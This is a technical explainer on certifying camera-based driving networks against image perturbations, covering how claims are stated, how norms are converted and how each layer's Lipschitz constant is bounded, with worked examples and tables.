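# Lipschitz bounds on neural encoders for certifying camera-based driving models

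## Driving models, small image changes and the Lipschitz constant

A camera-based driving model is a neural network that turns images from a vehicle's cameras into a driving output, such as a steering angle or a planned path. The first part of the network, the encoder, maps the images to features, an array of numbers that represents the scene. The rest, the decoder, maps the features to the output. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Knowing this constant for an encoder, or an upper bound on it, lets us calculate a limit on how far the features can move when the image changes by a given amount. If the driving output stays acceptable for every movement within that limit, we have proved that it stays acceptable for every image change up to that size, including changes nobody has tested.

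### From camera frame to driving output

The simplest driving models only steer. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network of about 250,000 parameters to steer from a single front camera. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) calls the design PilotNet. The network receives each frame as three planes of pixel values, which a fixed layer rescales. Five convolutional layers then slide small grids of learned weights across their inputs, so their outputs depend on local patterns such as the edge of a road. Three fully connected layers reduce the result to one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The number is zero on a straight road and negative in a left turn, and 0.02 means a right-hand curve with a radius of 50 metres.

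The natural choice is to treat the convolutional layers as the encoder and the fully connected layers as the decoder, though Bojarski and colleagues caution that training the whole network at once leaves no clean break between feature extraction and control. This matters little for a Lipschitz calculation, because the network can be split anywhere as long as the resulting claim covers both parts.

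Many recent models instead output a trajectory, a list of positions for the car at successive moments. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) describe the steps that several of these planners share. The planner joins images from the left, front and right cameras into one panorama, and the encoder turns it into a feature map of the scene as if seen from above. The planner also has a set of candidate trajectories that is the same for every image. A scoring head uses the features to score each candidate, and the car follows the one with the highest score. The planners they studied have no rule-based safety check after that choice.

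The candidate sets are large. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) describes a scorer that trains on 16,384 trajectories and runs on 8,192. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles into 262,144 candidates and discards most of them after a coarse first scoring. Its encoder produces image features without building the view from above. The planner in *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) adds three trajectories computed for the current scene to a standard set of 8,192 and drives the best one.

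A small change in the features changes a steering command slightly, or a lot if the decoder is steep. A planner with fixed candidate trajectories instead keeps the same trajectory until another candidate's score exceeds the current one's, and then its output jumps. Bouzidi and colleagues report that the gap between competing scores is often small.

### Small changes to an image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network that classifies photographs well can still misclassify one after a change too faint for a person to notice. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image, and for every network and sample they studied, they found one that was hard to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise is less effective at causing errors. On handwritten digits with pixel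 values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 caused every image to be misclassified, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but left about half correctly classified.

Driving models have the same weakness. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an imperceptible perturbation changes a predicted steering angle from 0.1° to 21°. Bouzidi and colleagues perturbed only the front camera of four planners and produced collisions in 26 to 51 percent of test scenarios, depending on the planner. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists other tasks vulnerable to such attacks, including sign recognition, vehicle detection and lane segmentation.

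Proofs about "small" image changes need a measure of size, and two are common. Let the perturbation δ be a list with one entry for each pixel value. Its Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest entry, ignoring sign. If only two pixel values change, by 0.03 and 0.04, the Euclidean norm is 0.05 and the maximum norm is 0.04. The perturbation budget is the largest norm that a claim covers. A maximum-norm budget of 8/255, as in the attacks on planners just mentioned, lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps at once. A Euclidean budget limits the combined size of the changes, so a large change to a few pixels can use as much of the budget as a faint change to many. The factor for converting a bound in one norm to a bound in the other depends on the number of pixel values.

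### The Lipschitz constant

For a function f, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Put x′ = x + δ and this becomes the basic inequality of the whole subject: the output changes by at most L times the size of the input change. The value of L depends on the norms chosen for input and output. For a smooth function with a single output and Euclidean distances, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out, L is simply the length of the steepest gradient anywhere in the domain.

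A toy model takes the brightness b of one pixel, from 0 to 1, and outputs a steering angle. The angle rises by 1 degree per unit of brightness up to b = 0.6, by 10 degrees per unit between 0.6 and 0.7, and by 1 degree per unit after that. The global Lipschitz constant, which covers all inputs, is the steepest slope, 10. If the camera records b = 0.3 and the brightness can change by up to 0.1 either way, the global constant bounds the steering change at 10 × 0.1 = 1 degree. But the brightness stays between 0.2 and 0.4, where the slope is 1, so the local constant is 1 and the steering angle can change by at most 0.1 degree.

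The local figure is ten times better here, but it holds only inside its region. If the budget grows to 0.35, the region extends into the steep stretch, where the old local constant does not apply.

Some functions have a local Lipschitz constant everywhere but no global one. One example is x², whose slope grows without limit. Another is standard self-attention, the core operation of transformer networks, because its internal scores grow with the square of the input (Delattre and Cao, 2025, *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*).

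### The margin certificate

For a steering output, the basic inequality is nearly a certificate. Here L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, and ε is the perturbation budget. If L · ε is no more than the steering error the car can tolerate, no perturbation within the budget causes an unacceptable error. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) used lane width to derive a tolerance of about 0.84 degrees of sustained steering error for a simulated car at 20 miles per hour.

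A classifier needs one more step, because its output is a choice. Suppose the network gives each class a score and picks the highest. Let M be the margin between the chosen class c and its closest competitor, and let L bound the Lipschitz constant of the map from image to score vector, in the Euclidean norm. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no perturbation smaller than

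M / (√2 · L)

changes the choice.

To prove this, suppose a perturbation δ moves the score vector by d. The length of d is at most L‖δ‖₂ by the definition of L. The gap between class c and a competitor j changes by d_c − d_j. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most √2 · √(d_c² + d_j²), which is at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂. Every gap was at least M before the perturbation, so if √2 · L‖δ‖₂ is less than M, every gap stays positive and c still has the highest score.

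The factor √2 appears because the top score can fall while a competitor's score rises. Suppose the score vector can move a distance of 1. Lowering only the top score by 1 closes the gap by 1. Lowering the top score by 0.71 and raising the competitor's by 0.71 uses the same total distance, since 0.71² + 0.71² is about 1, but closes the gap by 1.41, which is the worst case. If the maximum norm is used for both inputs and scores, each score can move by the full distance, and the factor becomes 2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for any p-norm.

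With a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, the certified radius is 3 / (10√2), or about 0.21. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, this radius covers a change of 54/255 in one value, or about 5/255 in each of a hundred values.

The same argument applies to a planner that chooses among candidate trajectories instead of classes. But it then proves more than safety requires, because switching between two nearly identical trajectories does no harm.

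### What bounds and attacks can prove

Researchers compute upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of a large network, not its exact value, and use attacks to search for harmful perturbations. A small enough bound can prove that no harmful perturbation of a given size exists, which a failed attack cannot do.

With a tolerance of half a degree and a perturbation budget of 0.1, the local bound for the one-pixel model at b = 0.3 is 0.1 degree. This is below the tolerance, so the output is provably safe for every perturbation in the budget. At b = 0.6, an attacker who raises the brightness to 0.7 moves the steering by a full degree, and one such example is enough to disprove the safety claim at that input. The global constant gives a bound of 1 degree at b = 0.3, which is above the tolerance even though the model is safe there. An upper bound above the tolerance therefore proves neither that the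 model is safe nor that it is unsafe. When Szegedy and colleagues published the first such bounds, they noted that large ones "do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples", while small ones rule them out.

A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because a better search might succeed, as has often happened. Tsuzuku and colleagues recall that many of the defences accepted at one leading machine-learning conference in 2018 proved inadequate soon after acceptance. Testers also cannot try every possible disturbance. Ghalan and colleagues calculate that ten strengths of a disturbance at each of 133 camera positions on one simulated road would make 10¹³³ combinations, and a disturbance that varies continuously has infinitely many strengths.

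The gap between the largest perturbation proved harmless and the smallest one shown to be harmful can be wide. Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median Euclidean radius of 0.012 for a small image classifier with ordinary training, while their attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97, about eighty times larger. The true threshold for a typical image lies somewhere between the two. Most of the technical work on Lipschitz bounds is an effort to narrow this gap.

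However tight the bound, a certificate shows only that an output is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues observe that if a model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. For example, a driving model that outputs "straight ahead" for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero and could be certified for any budget, but it could not follow a bend in the road. Researchers on classifiers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images on which the prediction is both right and certified at a given radius. For a driving model, too, someone has to show separately that the output on the unperturbed frame was a good one.

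### Early history

Szegedy and colleagues bounded the network's Lipschitz constant in the same work that reported the adversarial examples. They treated the network as a chain of layers, bounded the constant of each layer, and multiplied the bounds. For a linear layer, the constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the matrix's largest singular value. The usual step of setting negative values to zero never increases a distance. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits this product as the first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the bounds on the eight layers with learned weights ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. With a constant that large, even a margin of 10 certifies a Euclidean change of less than 0.00001.

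Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, published what they describe as the first guarantees specific to an individual input. They bounded the difference between two scores directly, which removes the need for the √2, and did so only within a ball around the input, so the certified radius can never exceed the ball's radius. They argue against global constants because a good classifier, like the one-pixel model, is nearly flat over wide regions and steep at the borders between classes, and a global constant reflects only the borders. In their experiments the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones. However, they worked the bound out only for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and the computation required grows quickly with more layers.

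A year later, Tsuzuku and colleagues returned to the global constant because it takes little compute, and changed how the network is trained. They add √2 · c · L to every score except that of the correct class, where c is the radius they want to certify and L is the current bound on the constant, so the network can reduce its error only by making its margins large relative to L. On the small classifier, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly more than the 0.97 that the attack had needed against the ordinarily trained version. On a 16-layer network for reading house numbers, which they believed to be the largest anyone had tried to certify, more than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 98.3 to 96.4 percent.

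## Stating the claim: budget, norm and tolerance

For an image classifier, a certified radius is a distance from one image. A driving model has several cameras, and software crops, joins and shrinks their frames before the encoder receives them, so "a change of 8/255 per pixel" can describe quite different sets of images. Before anyone computes a Lipschitz bound, the claim must specify which images may occur and which outputs are acceptable.

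### The parts of a checkable claim

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) has a plain version. Its network N finds the centre of a path in an image of 112 by 112 pixels. For a given image x₀, the property to prove is

for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, then ‖N(x) − N(x₀)‖∞ ≤ τ,

where ε is the perturbation budget and τ is the tolerance.

Verification programs usually receive such a claim as a description of a counterexample, an image within the budget whose output is outside the tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in an annual contest between such programs. The claim is true if a program proves that no such image exists, and false if it finds one. If time runs out first, the claim remains undecided.

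Computers round the results of arithmetic, so an output at the edge of the tolerance can pass on one machine and fail on another. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small fixed amount, so one program could prove a claim while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie exactly within the input budget. If its output breaks the limit only when the judges allow an error of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but does not count against a program that proved the claim.

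Most claims concern one recorded frame. "Certified on 90 percent of test frames" is a count of separate proofs, none of which covers the next frame the camera records. If a model takes in several frames at once, we must also specify how many may change. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, argue that the usual norm budget assumes an attacker who can add noise to every frame of a video. They instead allow changes to some of the frames, or to patches within consecutive frames, and find that these narrower sets of changes permit tighter bounds.

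### Before or after preprocessing

Bouzidi and colleagues define their attack budget on the raw frame. The attacker may change each value of the front camera's 900 by 1600 image by up to 8/255, as long as the values stay between 0 and 1. The planner then cuts 28 rows from the top and bottom of each frame and 416 columns from each side of the left and right frames. It joins the three frames and shrinks the panorama to 256 by 1024 pixels.

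A budget of 8/255 on the shrunken panorama is a different claim, because the images from all three cameras may change. The front camera supplies 1600 of the panorama's 3136 columns before shrinking, or about half. The panorama claim is also stronger if the software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones. Averaging changes of at most 8/255 gives a change of at most 8/255, so a proof for the panorama also covers the raw frame. Some resizing methods use negative weights to keep edges sharp, and these can enlarge a change.

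The last step before the encoder is usually normalisation, which subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides by another. Subtraction doesn't change the distance between two images, but division rescales it. With a divisor of 0.225, a pixel change of 0.031 becomes about 0.14. Anyone who bounds only the layers after normalisation must multiply the Lipschitz constant by 1/0.225, or about 4.4, before applying it to pixel values.

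The budget also needs a stated pixel scale. In the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, a traffic-sign benchmark has budgets from 1 to 15, and an image-classification benchmark has a budget of 1/255. The traffic-sign budgets make sense only for pixel values from 0 to 255, where a budget of 1 equals 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Converting between norms

If each of n pixel values changes by at most ε, the squared changes add up to at most nε². The Euclidean norm is therefore at most √n · ε, and it reaches that limit when every value changes by the full ε. For a budget of 8/255 per value, the limits are:

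| Where the budget applies | Pixel values | Largest Euclidean change |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera's part of the model input | about 401,000 | 19.9 |
| Whole model input, 3 × 256 × 1024 | 786,432 | 27.8 |
| Raw front frame, 3 × 900 × 1600 | 4,320,000 | 65.2 |
| Three raw frames | 12,960,000 | 112.9 |

This conversion is valid, but it makes the claim stricter than necessary. A Euclidean budget of 27.8 on the model input covers all faint noise of up to 8/255 per value, but it also covers many other changes, such as turning a square of 16 by 16 pixels from black to white, which has a norm of √768, or about 27.7. Such a square could hide a distant traffic light. The model could withstand all the faint noise but fail on the square, which would make the maximum-norm claim true and the Euclidean claim false.

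A small Euclidean radius guarantees very little against noise that affects the whole image. A certified radius of 0.5 on the model input lets every value change at once by only 0.5/887, about a seventh of one step on the 255-step scale.

### A constant belongs to two norms

Lipschitz constants need the same care. Bouzidi and colleagues define their encoder's constant from the maximum norm on images to the Frobenius norm on features, which is the Euclidean norm of all the feature values taken as one list. A product of spectral norms instead bounds the constant from Euclidean to Euclidean. If we write these constants as L∞→₂ and L₂→₂, the conversion above gives

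L₂→₂ ≤ L∞→₂ ≤ √n · L₂→₂.

The encoder determines where L∞→₂ falls in this range. For a feature that copies one pixel value, L∞→₂ and L₂→₂ are both 1. For a feature that averages all n values, L∞→₂ is also 1, because raising every value by ε raises the average by ε, but L₂→₂ is 1/√n, or about 0.0011 for the model input.

Suppose the product of an encoder's spectral norms is 5. A budget of 8/255 on the model input allows a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of up to 27.8, so the features can move by at most 5 × 27.8, or 139. Mistaking the 5 for a maximum-norm constant and multiplying it by 0.031 would give a limit of 0.16, which is 887 times too small and would make the certificate invalid. The opposite mistake, multiplying a maximum-norm constant by 27.8, gives a valid limit that is 887 times larger than necessary.

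### What output change is tolerable

The tolerance is an angle for steering and a number of metres for a distance estimate. The distance tolerance may need to be tighter for overestimates than for underestimates, because overestimating the gap to the car ahead is more dangerous.

A trajectory allows more choices of tolerance. The strictest condition requires the planner to keep the same candidate, which also rules out harmless switches. A looser one limits how far the trajectory may move. Bouzidi and colleagues use a single Euclidean distance between whole trajectories, in which every position has two coordinates and a heading. This distance mixes metres with angles and grows with the number of positions. If eight positions each shift by half a metre, it is 1.41. Separate limits on each position and heading are easier to interpret. We could also list the dangerous candidates and require that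 the planner select none of them. This is closest to the actual safety requirement, but someone has to draw up a new list for every scene, because the same path may be safe on an empty road and fatal behind a stopped lorry.

### Budgets on features

Researchers can also perturb the features directly and check whether the decoder's output stays within the tolerance. A claim about feature changes makes sense when the disturbance arises in the features, for example when compression reduces their precision on the way to another processor. It can also help prove a claim about camera images. If the decoder tolerates every feature change up to r, and the encoder's Lipschitz constant is at most L, then the whole model tolerates every image change up to r / L.

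Without L, we can't relate the radius r to changes in the camera image, because feature values have no physical unit. If we multiply all the features by ten and divide the decoder's first-layer weights by ten, the model drives exactly as before, but its certified feature radius is ten times larger. With r = 2 and L = 5, both in Euclidean norms, the image radius is 0.4. Spread evenly over the whole input, that changes each pixel value by about a ninth of one step.

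A harmful feature change is just as hard to interpret on its own, because the ball of radius r contains arrays that the encoder would not produce from any image, and the change may lead to one of these.

A generative model can provide a more direct link to images. It turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, so a budget on the latent vector describes a set of images. One benchmark in the contest joins an image generator to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) takes a similar approach to driving, deriving latent regions from front-camera images and then from images with altered brightness or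 motion blur. These proofs cover the images the generator can produce, and someone still has to show that those images resemble what a real camera would record.

### Patches, fog and darkness

A sticker on the car ahead can turn black pixels white, so a maximum-norm budget that includes it would have to be 1, which allows every possible image. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore specify the patch's location and let its pixels take any value from 0 to 1. They put the patch on a nearby vehicle, scaled to half of the vehicle's bounding box. A proof would have to cover every placement the claim allows and the changes in the patch's size and angle as the car approaches.

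Fog and darkness change nearly every pixel, but in a coordinated way. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a norm ball large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images no camera could form. They render the same view twice in a driving simulator, once in clear weather and once in, say, fog, and blend the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The unknown is now one number, s, instead of thousands of pixel values. A Lipschitz constant is still useful, but it now measures the change in steering per unit of s. Cropping and shrinking are linear, so blending the two small images gives the same result as blending the full-size ones and then cropping and shrinking the blend.

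They had tried other descriptions first. A standard formula for fog reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog. Paired photographs of real roads came from separate drives, so the viewpoint changed along with the weather. Rain did not work either, because the simulator draws it with a random element that changes over time. The proof covers only the blends, which are also imperfect. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so thin fog does not look exactly like a faint overlay of thick fog.

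Image filters are another option. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) applied a fog filter to 500 driving images and certified the steering decision for 96.2 percent of them at the lowest strength and 61.7 percent at the highest. It left out geometric changes such as rotation because they change the correct steering angle.

### Camera motion

When a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns by one degree, the centre of the picture shifts by about 17 pixels. Pixels near a sharp edge may go from black to white even though the scene is the same. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) therefore states the budget in degrees and metres, using up to three angles and three displacements to describe the camera's motion.

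The method turns an interval of camera positions into limits on each pixel value. For a flat surface, such as a traffic sign or a road marking, a formula called a homography maps each pixel in a new view to its source point in the original image. Interpolating between the pixels around that point gives the new value. As the camera turns, each pixel value therefore follows a curve that can be calculated exactly.

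Next, the program encloses each curve between straight segments fitted above and below it at sample points, but the curve may cross them between samples. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast the gap between segment and curve can change, and so how large a crossing could be. The program splits the interval until it has bounded the worst crossing to within a set error, then shifts the segment by that amount. A verifier uses the resulting limits for all pixels to check the network's output. The constant used to bound the crossings limits the change in a pixel value per degree or metre of camera motion, and is separate from the encoder's constant.

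The proof assumes that the lens is known, the scene is flat and no object blocks the surface as the camera moves. The scene need not be flat if the camera only rotates. The program must also fill in the pixels that enter at the edge of the picture. On a set of small photographs, with a sideways turn of up to 2.5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 34 percent of cases with black edges and 42 percent with mirrored ones.

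Certification rates fall quickly as the motion grows. For handwritten digits, the rate was 76 percent for rotations of up to 1 degree, 25 percent for up to 5 degrees and zero for up to 10. For traffic signs, it was zero for every type of motion tested, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and displacements of up to a metre. A classifier that judges whether a runway is visible, trained without a robustness objective, reached 16 percent for displacements of 10 centimetres and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. Camera motion does not necessarily fool the network in the uncertified cases, because the verifier ran out of time on 178 traffic-sign cases and the straight-line limits admit some images that no camera position would produce.

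Those tests vary one angle or displacement at a time. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) varies all three angles and all three displacements of a robot's camera together, by up to 1 degree and 1 millimetre in either direction. It draws each value uniformly at random, and that distribution is part of the claim because the guarantee is probabilistic.

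A claim about steering under camera rotation must specify whether the camera slipped on its mount or the whole car turned. The correct steering angle is unchanged if only the camera slipped, but it may change if the car turned, in which case keeping the output stable would be a fault. Stop sign classification doesn't need this distinction because the correct label is the same either way.

### A template for the claim

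A complete claim fills every blank in the following statement:

> For the network ____ and each frame in ____, let the images from ____ undergo any ____ of size at most ____, applied at ____, while ____ stays fixed. Then ____ differs from its value on the unperturbed frame by at most ____. The proof assumes ____.

The two columns on the right fill it in for pixel noise and for a camera that has slipped on its mount. The tolerances are only examples.

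| Blank | Pixel noise | Slipped camera |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Planner with listed weights, 32-bit arithmetic | Steering network with listed weights, 32-bit arithmetic |
| Frames | 500 listed test frames, each on its own | 500 listed test frames, each on its own |
| Cameras | Front camera, current frame only | Front camera, current frame only |
| Kind of change | Change to pixel values | Sideways turn of the camera |
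| Size | 8/255 in maximum norm, values from 0 to 1 | 1 degree either way |
| Stage | Raw 900 × 1600 frame, before cropping | Camera mount, before the image forms |
| Held fixed | Side cameras, vehicle speed | Car's position and heading, scene, lighting |
| Output | Each position on the trajectory | Steering angle |
| Tolerance | 0.5 metres | 0.5 degrees |
| Assumptions | Perturbed values stay between 0 and 1 | Known lens, mirrored pixels at the image edge |

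## Bounding the encoder layer by layer

Once the budget and the norms are fixed, a certificate still needs L, an upper bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, but the constants of single layers are much easier to find. The product bound multiplies them to get L, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet. If the first layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the second by at most 2, the two in sequence stretch them by at most 6. All distances in this section are Euclidean.

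The table gives the constant of each common part. The stride is the number of positions a filter or pooling window moves between consecutive outputs.

| Part of the encoder | Constant, or an upper bound |
|---|---|
| Dense layer | Spectral norm of the weight matrix |
| Convolution | Spectral norm of the equivalent, much larger matrix |
| Batch normalisation | Largest channel scale (1 if folded into the convolution) |
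| ReLU, tanh | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 |
| GELU, Swish | About 1.13 and 1.1 |
| Average pooling, k × k windows without overlap | 1/k |
| Max-pooling, windows without overlap | 1 |
| Max-pooling, 3 × 3 windows, stride 2 | 2 |
| Max-pooling, 3 × 3 windows, stride 1 | 3 |
| Residual block x + φ(x) | 1 + constant of φ |
| Separate cameras, features stored side by side | Largest of the cameras' constants |

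The activation constants come from Luo and colleagues, who corrected some published values. Earlier papers gave 1 for the sigmoid, which is safe but four times too large. Using 1 for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, is unsafe because its constant is about 1.13. Over twelve GELU layers, this error makes the product too small by a factor of 1.13¹², or about 4.3.

### Spectral norms from below and from above

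A dense layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias. The bias cancels in the difference between two outputs, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W.

Some upper bounds on this norm are easy to compute, such as the Frobenius norm, or the square root of the largest row sum times the largest column sum, using the absolute values of the entries. But *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found that such formulas overestimate the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16 on a set of small classifiers. Multiplied across the layers, these factors gave a total overestimate of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, enough to make every certificate useless.

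The usual way to estimate the spectral norm of W is power iteration. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the estimate is the factor by which W stretches the current vector. W cannot stretch any vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below.

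Gram iteration replaces a matrix W with WᵀW, whose singular values are the squares of W's, and repeats this until the largest singular value is much larger than the rest. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be less than the largest singular value. After k rounds, the 2ᵏ-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm is therefore an upper bound on the spectral norm of W. In practice, the program rescales the matrix in each round to prevent overflow, and it must undo the rescaling at the end for the bound to hold.

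For W = diag(3, 2), whose spectral norm is 3, with power iteration starting from a vector in the direction (1, 1), the two methods give:

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.550 | 3.606 |
| 1 | 2.859 | 3.138 |
| 2 | 2.969 | 3.014 |
| 3 | 2.994 | 3.0003 |

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) compared power iteration with Gram iteration on random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices. Power iteration's estimate was 3.3 percent too low on average after 10 rounds and 0.14 percent too low after 100. Gram iteration's estimate was 0.0007 percent too high after 10 rounds, which took about a fifth of the time of 100 rounds of power iteration.

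Underestimating each layer's norm by 3.3 percent shrinks the product over twenty layers to about 51 percent of its proper value. The certified radius is the margin divided by a multiple of L, so it nearly doubles. The larger radius might still be safe, because the full product is usually well above the true Lipschitz constant, but there is no proof that it is. Power iteration is therefore accurate enough to guide training but not to certify a model, which requires an upper bound.

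### Convolutions

A convolution is also a linear layer, but its matrix is very large. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a map of 56 by 56 positions has a square matrix with 200,704 rows, although its 3 by 3 filters contain only 36,864 weights.

A convolution's norm generally differs from the spectral norm of the small matrix that holds each output channel's weights in one row. For example, a single 3 by 3 filter with every weight equal to 1/9 becomes a row with Euclidean norm 1/3. But the filter averages its window, so raising every pixel of a large image by the same amount raises nearly every output by that amount. The convolution's norm is therefore close to 1, about three times the norm of the small matrix.

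The Fourier transform gives a correct way to compute the spectral norm. If the image wraps around, so that a filter running off the right edge re-enters on the left, the layer's matrix splits in Fourier space into separate blocks, one for each frequency. The layer above has 3,136 blocks of 64 by 64, and its spectral norm is the largest norm among them. Delattre and colleagues ran Gram iteration on all the blocks in parallel. For ResNet-18, a widely used image network with 20 convolutions, this took 0.04 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for an exact decomposition of every block.

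Most encoders pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, which changes the norm slightly. In the published values for one ResNet-18 layer, the wrap-around norm is 4.39, while power iteration with zero padding gives 4.41. Power iteration can only underestimate the norm, so 4.39 is not a valid upper bound for that layer.

Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, proved a correction. For a k by k filter on an n by n map, multiply the wrap-around bound by

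(1 / (1 − α))^(1/2ᵗ), with α = 2ᵗ⌊k/2⌋ / n,

where t is 1 for the original matrix and rises by 1 with each Gram round, and α must be less than 1. With 3 by 3 filters, a 56 by 56 map and t = 3, the correction adds about 2 percent. On a 7 by 7 map, t can be at most 2 and the correction reaches 24 percent. We can avoid most of this by calculating as if the map were larger, because a zero-padded convolution on a small map is part of the same convolution on a bigger one.

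The second method needs no correction. It applies Gram iteration to the filters by repeatedly convolving them with themselves, and bounds the norm by sums of absolute values. In tests on layers small enough to compute the norm exactly, this method was the most accurate, while power iteration still underestimated the norm after 100 rounds.

A convolution with stride 2 keeps a quarter of the outputs of the same convolution with stride 1. Dropping outputs cannot increase the distance between two output vectors, so the stride-1 Lipschitz bound also holds for stride 2.

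### Batch normalisation, pooling and residual blocks

Batch normalisation scales and shifts each channel. During training the scale depends on the other images in the batch, but in a finished model it is fixed at γ/√(σ² + ε), where γ is a learned weight, σ² a stored variance and ε a small constant. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest scale in absolute value. Delattre and colleagues remark that calculations of a network's overall constant rarely include this layer, yet leaving out a scale of 5 makes a certificate wrong by a factor of 5.

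Folding the batch normalisation scales into the preceding convolution before computing the norm can give a tighter bound. This means multiplying each output channel's weights by that channel's scale. Suppose two separate channels amplify their inputs by 4 and 0.1, and batch normalisation then scales them by 0.5 and 10. Bounding the two steps separately gives 4 × 10 = 40. After folding, the channels amplify by 2 and 1, so the bound is 2.

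Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window, so each output changes by no more than the largest input change in its window. If the windows don't overlap, each input can affect only one output, and the Lipschitz constant is 1 (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024, *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*). With 3 by 3 windows and stride 1, an input belongs to as many as nine windows. The squared output changes can then add up to nine times the squared input changes, so the distance grows by a factor of up to √9 = 3. One bright pixel on a dark background reaches this limit, because brightening it raises nine outputs equally. ResNet-18 uses stride 2, which puts each input in at most four windows and gives a constant of 2. Delattre and colleagues' published formula omits the square root and gives 9 and 4, which are valid bounds but larger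 than necessary.

A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers, φ. When the input changes, φ's output can change in the same direction, so the block's Lipschitz bound is 1 + Lip(φ). If the layers before the block have a bound of L, the bound after it is L · (1 + Lip(φ)). Delattre and colleagues print this as L + Lip(φ), which can't be right. If the earlier layers multiply their input by 5 and φ multiplies its input by 3, the network up to the end of the block multiplies its input by 20, but the printed rule gives a bound of 8.

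Some encoders combine features from several depths, so their layers form a branching graph. Luo and colleagues show that we can bound such an encoder by working through the graph in order. Where branches are added, we add their bounds. Where two branches with bounds L₁ and L₂ take the same input and their outputs are concatenated, the combined bound is √(L₁² + L₂²).

### Several cameras and the view from above

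Some encoders process each camera's frame separately and store the features side by side, so the perturbation also splits into one part per camera. If the same network, with Lipschitz bound L, processes three frames, the total squared feature change is at most L² times the sum of the three squared image changes. The bound for all three cameras together is therefore L, not 3L. If the encoder instead adds the features of two cameras where their views overlap, the bound rises to √2 · L.

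The simplest way to turn the camera view into a top-down map is to use the known camera positions to find where each map cell appears in an image, then fill the cell with a weighted average of the nearest features. The weights don't depend on the pixel values, so this step is linear and the row-and-column formula bounds it. For a single camera, each row sums to 1. A column sum is the total weight of one image feature across the map, which can be large because a small patch of image near the horizon covers a long stretch of road. If one feature alone fills 400 distant cells, its column sum is 400 and the bound is √(1 × 400) = 20.

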